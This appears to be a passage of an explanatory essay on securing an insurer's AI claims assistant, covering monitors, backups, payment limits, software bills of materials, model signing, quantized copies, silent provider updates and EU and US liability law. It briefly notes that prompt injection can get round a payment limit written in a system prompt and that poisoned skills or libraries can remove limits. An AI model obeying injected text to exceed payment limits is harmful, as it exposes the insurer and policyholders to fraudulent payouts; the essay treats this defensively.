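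The FDA asks in its paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring of medical devices, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The 1986 evidence suggests they could help, but multiplying the agent's error rate by the device's does not reliably show how often both will fail together. An insurer that has a second model read each letter should use its own test letters to measure how often both models are wrong on the same one.

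A check that uses different information is better still. The insurer could ask policyholders to type in the sum when they upload a letter. The model might misread a smudged 7 and the policyholder might mistype it, but they are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware designers, who look for ways that parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on separate designs to differ by luck.

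### Safeguards that fail

Every safeguard is another part that can break. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components. A safeguard can also let an attacker in, as the security scanner Trivy did at LiteLLM.

This is a good argument against some safeguards, but how a safeguard fails matters a great deal. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of payments, a handler has one extra claim to look at each day. If it breaks down completely, payments stop and everybody knows. Either failure costs little compared with £75,000. Where a safeguard runs also matters, as it did with Trivy. A monitor that imports 50 packages would put all 50 next to the payment key, so the team should write it without any packages if it can.

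Backups have the opposite problem, because they can be broken for months without anyone knowing. The key for the backup model expires, the provider retires the model, or a programmer adds a field to the main prompt and forgets the other one. Suppose something like this happens about once a year, at random. If nobody tries the backup, the chance that it is broken after a year is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or 63%. If the team tests it at regular intervals and repairs it at once, the average chance is roughly

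*T* / 2*M*

where *T* is the time between tests and *M* the average time between breakages. A monthly test gives about 4% and a weekly one about 1%.

The simplest way to test the backup is to use it. If the assistant sends it 2% of ordinary letters, or four a day, a complete breakdown will show up within a day or so. The team can also send those letters to the main model and compare the answers. This test won't show whether the backup can handle all 200 letters a day, or whether its provider will have enough capacity when thousands of other customers switch over in the same hour.

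Human fallback needs practice too. If an insurer halves its claims department because the assistant works well, the remaining staff may not be able to handle a day's letters by hand. Every few months, the insurer could have them process one morning's letters without the assistant and measure how long it takes.

### What belongs in the base codebase

The team should write its own monitor, delay, approval screen, payment log and switch to the backup. These parts have to work when an outside part fails, and the base codebase is the only part of the product the team can read, test, freeze and repair without asking anyone. Most are also easy to write. For example, a database lookup can stop anyone from being paid twice for one claim, so that check doesn't need a language model.

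A line in the system prompt that forbids payments above £2,000 is worth having because the model will usually follow it, which may save the monitor some work. But prompt injection can get round it, so it doesn't enforce a limit. A payment limit in the gateway library would be firmer, but an attacker who poisoned the library could remove it. A limit in a skill could be bypassed by prompt injection or removed by an attacker who poisoned the skill.

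The limit on the bank account is the exception, and belongs with the payment service, outside the team's own systems. The team's code can also be wrong, for example by confusing pence with pounds, and anyone who breaks into the insurer's servers can edit the monitor. The payment service's limit still applies in both cases, provided that the plugin's key can't change it.

Someone will eventually want to raise these limits. If 600 letters arrive in a day after a storm, the account could be empty by ten in the morning and a manager might ask for £500,000. The request may be reasonable, but it should still need two people's approval, so that one stolen token isn't enough, as it was at LiteLLM in October. The increase should also alert several other people and expire on a set date.

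## Component inventories, signatures and legal responsibility

Limits on payments reduce the harm a faulty component can do, but the insurer also needs to know which components it has. When the malicious LiteLLM release came out in October 2026, companies had to search their machines for it unless they had an up-to-date list of components to search instead.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from 13 other countries helped write, sets out 17 pieces of information that an SBOM should contain. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence, hash and relationship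 to other components.

CISA wants the list to include indirect dependencies, however deep they go. The insurer could then conclude that a newly reported flaw didn't affect it if the faulty component wasn't on the list. An incomplete list could lead the insurer to dismiss a flaw that does affect it.

Two formats for component inventories are widely used. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is an ISO standard, and CycloneDX is a standard of the industry body Ecma. Both now have fields for AI models and datasets.

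### What an AI inventory adds

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed in May 2026 on what an SBOM for AI should contain. Their guidelines (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) are voluntary and add to the ordinary minimum elements. They sort the information into seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The entry for each model should include a hash, the training methods and the lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. The entry for each dataset should record who collected it, how, and what they did to it afterwards.

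The table shows part of such a list for the claims assistant. The search model's details are invented.

| Field | Downloaded search model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | A company that fine-tunes search models | OpenAI |
| Version | Commit `4e1f09…` | `gpt-6-sol`; anything more exact is unknown |
| Hash of the weights | SHA-256, `9b1c52…` | Unknown |
| Derived from | A general English model, with its own entry | Unknown |
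| Training | Fine-tuned on questions from online shoppers | Only what OpenAI publishes |
| Origin of the data | Shopping sites; the first model's web text is unknown | Only what OpenAI publishes |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's business terms |

The first column is useful even though it has a gap. A claims employee who saw that the model had learned from shoppers' questions might think to test it on "escape of water". The second column is mostly empty, but CISA wants authors to write "unknown" rather than leave a field out, and to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding.

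The G7 group considered adding a field for how much an AI system decides by itself, but left it out. The insurer should probably add one anyway, since a model that can trigger payments needs more attention than one that drafts letters. The group also warns that an inventory does little unless its data goes into other tools, such as those that look up known flaws.

### How complete the lists are

Companies usually generate SBOMs with a tool, and different tools give different results. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency.

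| Tool | Average share of JavaScript dependencies found | Average share of Rust dependencies found |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72–99.91% | 99.34–100% |

These figures make Syft and Trivy look worse than they are. Most of the differences came from design choices, such as which kinds of dependency a tool counts. The lockfiles also included packages that only the developers need, so a package missing from the SBOM may not be in the finished product either. But a buyer can't easily tell from an SBOM which kinds of dependency the tool counted. When a project had no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list, which a careless reader could take to mean that the program had no dependencies.

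Supplier and licence fields are less reliable than package names. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on these fields, often because the projects had recorded the information badly.

Inventories of models have bigger gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic generator to make inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator also scored each inventory for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100. That average overstates completeness, because every inventory got 20 points for fields such as the format's name and a serial number.

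| Information | Share of inventories that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every inventory had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder. The count for intended use was zero, probably because the generator fails to pick it up, since many publishers do write about what their models are for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. The figures therefore measure what a company would get by running this tool, which is less than a patient person could find by reading.

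### Hashes, signatures and build records

An inventory's claims can't be verified unless someone can check them against the files, and the simplest way to do that is with a hash. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same number. If the insurer records the search model's hash when it tests the model, it can confirm a year later that the file on its server is the same.

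A hash that the insurer finds on a website is weaker evidence, because an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this with two keys, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash.

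A model consists of many files, so signing it takes a few more steps. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF):

1. The publisher computes a hash for each file, including the weights, the tokenizer and the settings.
2. It puts all the hashes in one list, called a manifest.
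3. It signs the manifest and publishes the signature as a separate file.
4. The user checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected publisher.
5. The user recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.

Signing the whole list matters because a mixture of genuine files can still be wrong. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's template, and every signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it.

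Some big publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format.

Build provenance is a record of the source code, build system and instructions used to make a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades such records. At level 1 the record exists, which helps to catch mistakes. At level 2 a hosted build system generates and signs it, so users can detect tampering that happened after the build. At level 3 the build system is also hardened against tampering during the build.

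A user can then refuse any package that didn't come from the expected build system. This rule would have blocked the LiteLLM versions of March 2026, which the attackers uploaded directly, but not the October version, which LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed.

| Successful check | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash somebody recorded | That file may already have been malicious |
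| Signature | Whoever controlled a certain key or account signed exactly these files | A thief may have used the key |
| Build provenance | A certain build system made the package from certain source code | The source code may be faulty or malicious |

None of these checks shows that a model behaves well. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that publishers also sign statements about a model's behaviour, such as test scores, because a signature ties the statement to one exact model and to someone who would lose credibility if it were false. The signature shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true. SLSA's levels likewise don't cover code quality, malicious producers or the safety of a package's dependencies.

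### Signed weights and the copies people run

Many people who run open-weight models use quantized copies, often made by someone other than the original publisher. The publisher's signature doesn't cover these copies. The person who made a copy can sign it, but that doesn't prove it was converted faithfully from the signed weights. To prove that, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

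In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of converted model copies on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which affects how the computer rounds numbers. The usual file format has no field for this information, so it was almost inevitable that no repository would have a complete record.

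Liu and Tsai showed that some of the copies can be reproduced. They tried four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After working out two missing details, one about rounding and one about the precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on ordinary PC processors. They also found a compiler setting, which publishers could adopt immediately, that made the results identical on all the machines they tested with almost no loss of quality.

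The insurer can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and doing the quantization itself. That takes some skill and a few hours of computing, and the insurer then knows where its copy came from. The copy would still contain any backdoor in the original.

### Why hosted models mostly escape

All these checks need a file, which a customer who rents a model never receives. An SBOM could list the parts of a hosted service, but CISA points out that such services change so often that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the provider and the customer.

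The insurer's inventory should name the host as well as the model, because hosts treat the same model differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. They also found no content policies tied to a particular model version at any of the nine providers in their scorecard.

One alternative is Replicate's practice of labelling each model version with a hash and keeping old versions available. The insurer could record the hash in its inventory next to its test results and keep requesting that exact version. If OpenAI or Anthropic used a single label to cover weights, system prompt, filters and serving settings, customers could see that something had changed without learning trade secrets. A dishonest host could still lie about the label, but most known problems came from honest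 companies making unannounced changes, which an automatic label would reveal.

### The European laws

Suppose the insurer also sells home insurance in Ireland, so EU law applies to that part of its business. Three laws matter most. A 2026 amendment changed some of the AI Act's dates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

| Law | Dates | Does it cover the claims assistant? |
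|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Those for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. | Mostly not, since home-insurance claims aren't a listed high-risk use |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Probably not while it runs only on the insurer's servers; an app that customers download would be covered |
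| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | Possibly, if it contributes to an injury or to damage to property |

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it into service under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it. The insurer is both provider and deployer of its own assistant. OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model inside the assistant.

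Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists pricing life and health insurance as a high-risk use, so an insurer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for pricing health cover would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

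The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The insurer can't rely on this rule for its burst-pipe letters, so it has to negotiate similar terms itself.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them, and to keep the documentation up to date. Open-source models are largely exempt. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that an AI inventory could help companies meet some of the Act's obligations.

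It isn't clear how much of this applies to a silent update. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the rules depend on phrases such as "substantial modification" without setting a threshold for changes to filters, prompts or routing. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold based on computing power, which suits fine-tuning but would miss a new system prompt. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log any change to filters, prompts or routing, update their documentation when measured behaviour drifts, and repeat their safety tests when capabilities change markedly. They admit that providers might learn to keep the chosen measurements steady while other behaviour changed.

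The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. A manufacturer must take care that outside components, including free ones, don't make its product insecure. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainers and deal with the flaw in its own product. It must also include an SBOM in its technical documentation, but doesn't have to publish it.

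The Act requires the SBOM to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", which is much less than CISA asks for. A maker that used LiteLLM only through another package could meet this minimum without listing LiteLLM, and would have had no quick way to learn in March that it was exposed.

A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. These reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before the main rules take effect.

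The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects caused by its later updates, as long as the software remains under its control. Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

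Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they didn't use for work. It doesn't cover a policyholder whom the assistant underpays, because that loss is financial.

### American law and the providers' contracts

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. CISA's list of minimum elements is guidance, and product liability is mostly state law. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead. That case concerned a death, however, and businesses that lose only money usually have to rely on their contracts.

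State insurance regulators hold the insurer responsible regardless of who made the AI model. Their national association adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, which many states have since issued. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to vet outside suppliers of AI and to seek the right to audit them.

Standard contracts for hosted models give customers little recourse when a wrong answer causes a loss. They typically make no promise that the answers are accurate, exclude indirect losses, and cap the provider's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. Providers have a reasonable argument for these terms. OpenAI can't know whether a customer uses its model to write birthday cards or to pay claims, and it charges the same few cents for either. If it had to cover losses from every use, the price would rise for everyone.

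The insurer can still ask for a dated notice of every change that affects its model, permission to test the model on its own letters, and a promise that the provider will keep its deployment records for a few years. A small customer will probably get none of these. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives insurers some leverage because it requires certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, including audit rights where the service supports a critical function. In a small survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of respondents said their organisations had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

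### Who pays for a missing page

Suppose the insurer starts using the assistant in Ireland in January 2027. On Monday 1 March the provider updates the software that prepares scanned documents for the model, and from then on the model receives only the first page of each letter. The model's name stays the same and the provider publishes no notice. The insurer finds out on Friday 12 March, after 2,000 letters.

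In 100 of those letters, the second page listed more damage, and the assistant paid these policyholders an average of €600 too little. One other policyholder wrote on the second page that the kitchen ceiling was sagging. The insurer normally phones such people within the hour, but this time nobody did. Two days later, part of the ceiling fell and broke the policyholder's arm.

The underpaid policyholders have the easiest case. Their contract is with the insurer, which owes them the missing €60,000 regardless of what its software did. The insurer would have owed that money even without the error, so its loss is mainly the work of rechecking 2,000 letters, about 67 hours at two minutes each.

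The insurer could try to recover that cost from the provider. But if it pays two cents a letter for 50,000 letters a year, a cap of one year's fees limits the claim to €1,000. The provider may also argue that it never promised to read every page. If the fault had caused €60,000 of overpayments, the same cap would apply, and the insurer would have to bear nearly all the loss or ask its customers for the money back.

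The policyholder with the broken arm could claim under the new Directive. The insurer may count as the manufacturer because it built the assistant for its own use, and the provider may be liable as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the policyholder can claim the full amount from either, and the provider's contract with the insurer can't remove that right.

This claim is far from certain to succeed. A court would have to accept that people are entitled to expect a claims assistant to notice danger, and that a phone call would have prevented the injury. The provider would argue that its model was not a safety device, and both companies would point out that the policyholder knew about the ceiling. An ordinary negligence claim against the insurer might be simpler. The insurer's defence would be stronger if it had done the weekly check of 50 random letters. With one letter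 in 20 affected, the check would have had a 92% chance of including an affected letter in the first week, so a court might ask why the insurer hadn't done it.

| Party | What it holds | What that could show |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | Copies of their letters, photographs, payment notices | What they told the insurer, and when |
| Insurer | Scans, the exact requests it sent, the replies, daily test results, its component inventory | That both pages left its system, and that the answers changed on 1 March |
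| Gateway library's maintainers | Source code, signatures and build records for each release | Which code the insurer's version came from |
| Provider | Deployment records, old and new settings, its own test results | What changed, who approved it, and whether anyone tested a two-page letter |

The insurer can rule out the gateway by rerunning its pinned version with a saved request and checking that both pages pass through. It can't examine the provider's software or repeat the test on the old version, because that version is gone. The injured policyholder has even less evidence.

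The Directive takes account of this imbalance. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut that presumption. American courts can also order companies to hand over records once a lawsuit is under way. The insurer's dispute with the provider falls outside the Directive, so disclosure there would depend on the contract and national rules of procedure.

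The most valuable item in the insurer's files is the exact request it sent to the provider, including both pages. Many programs log only the reply. If the insurer had logged only that, it couldn't show whether the provider had lost the second page or the insurer's own upload form had never sent it, and the provider would have no reason to say which. Saved requests contain medical details and bank accounts, so the insurer can't keep them forever, but it should keep them at least as long as a policyholder has to bring a claim.
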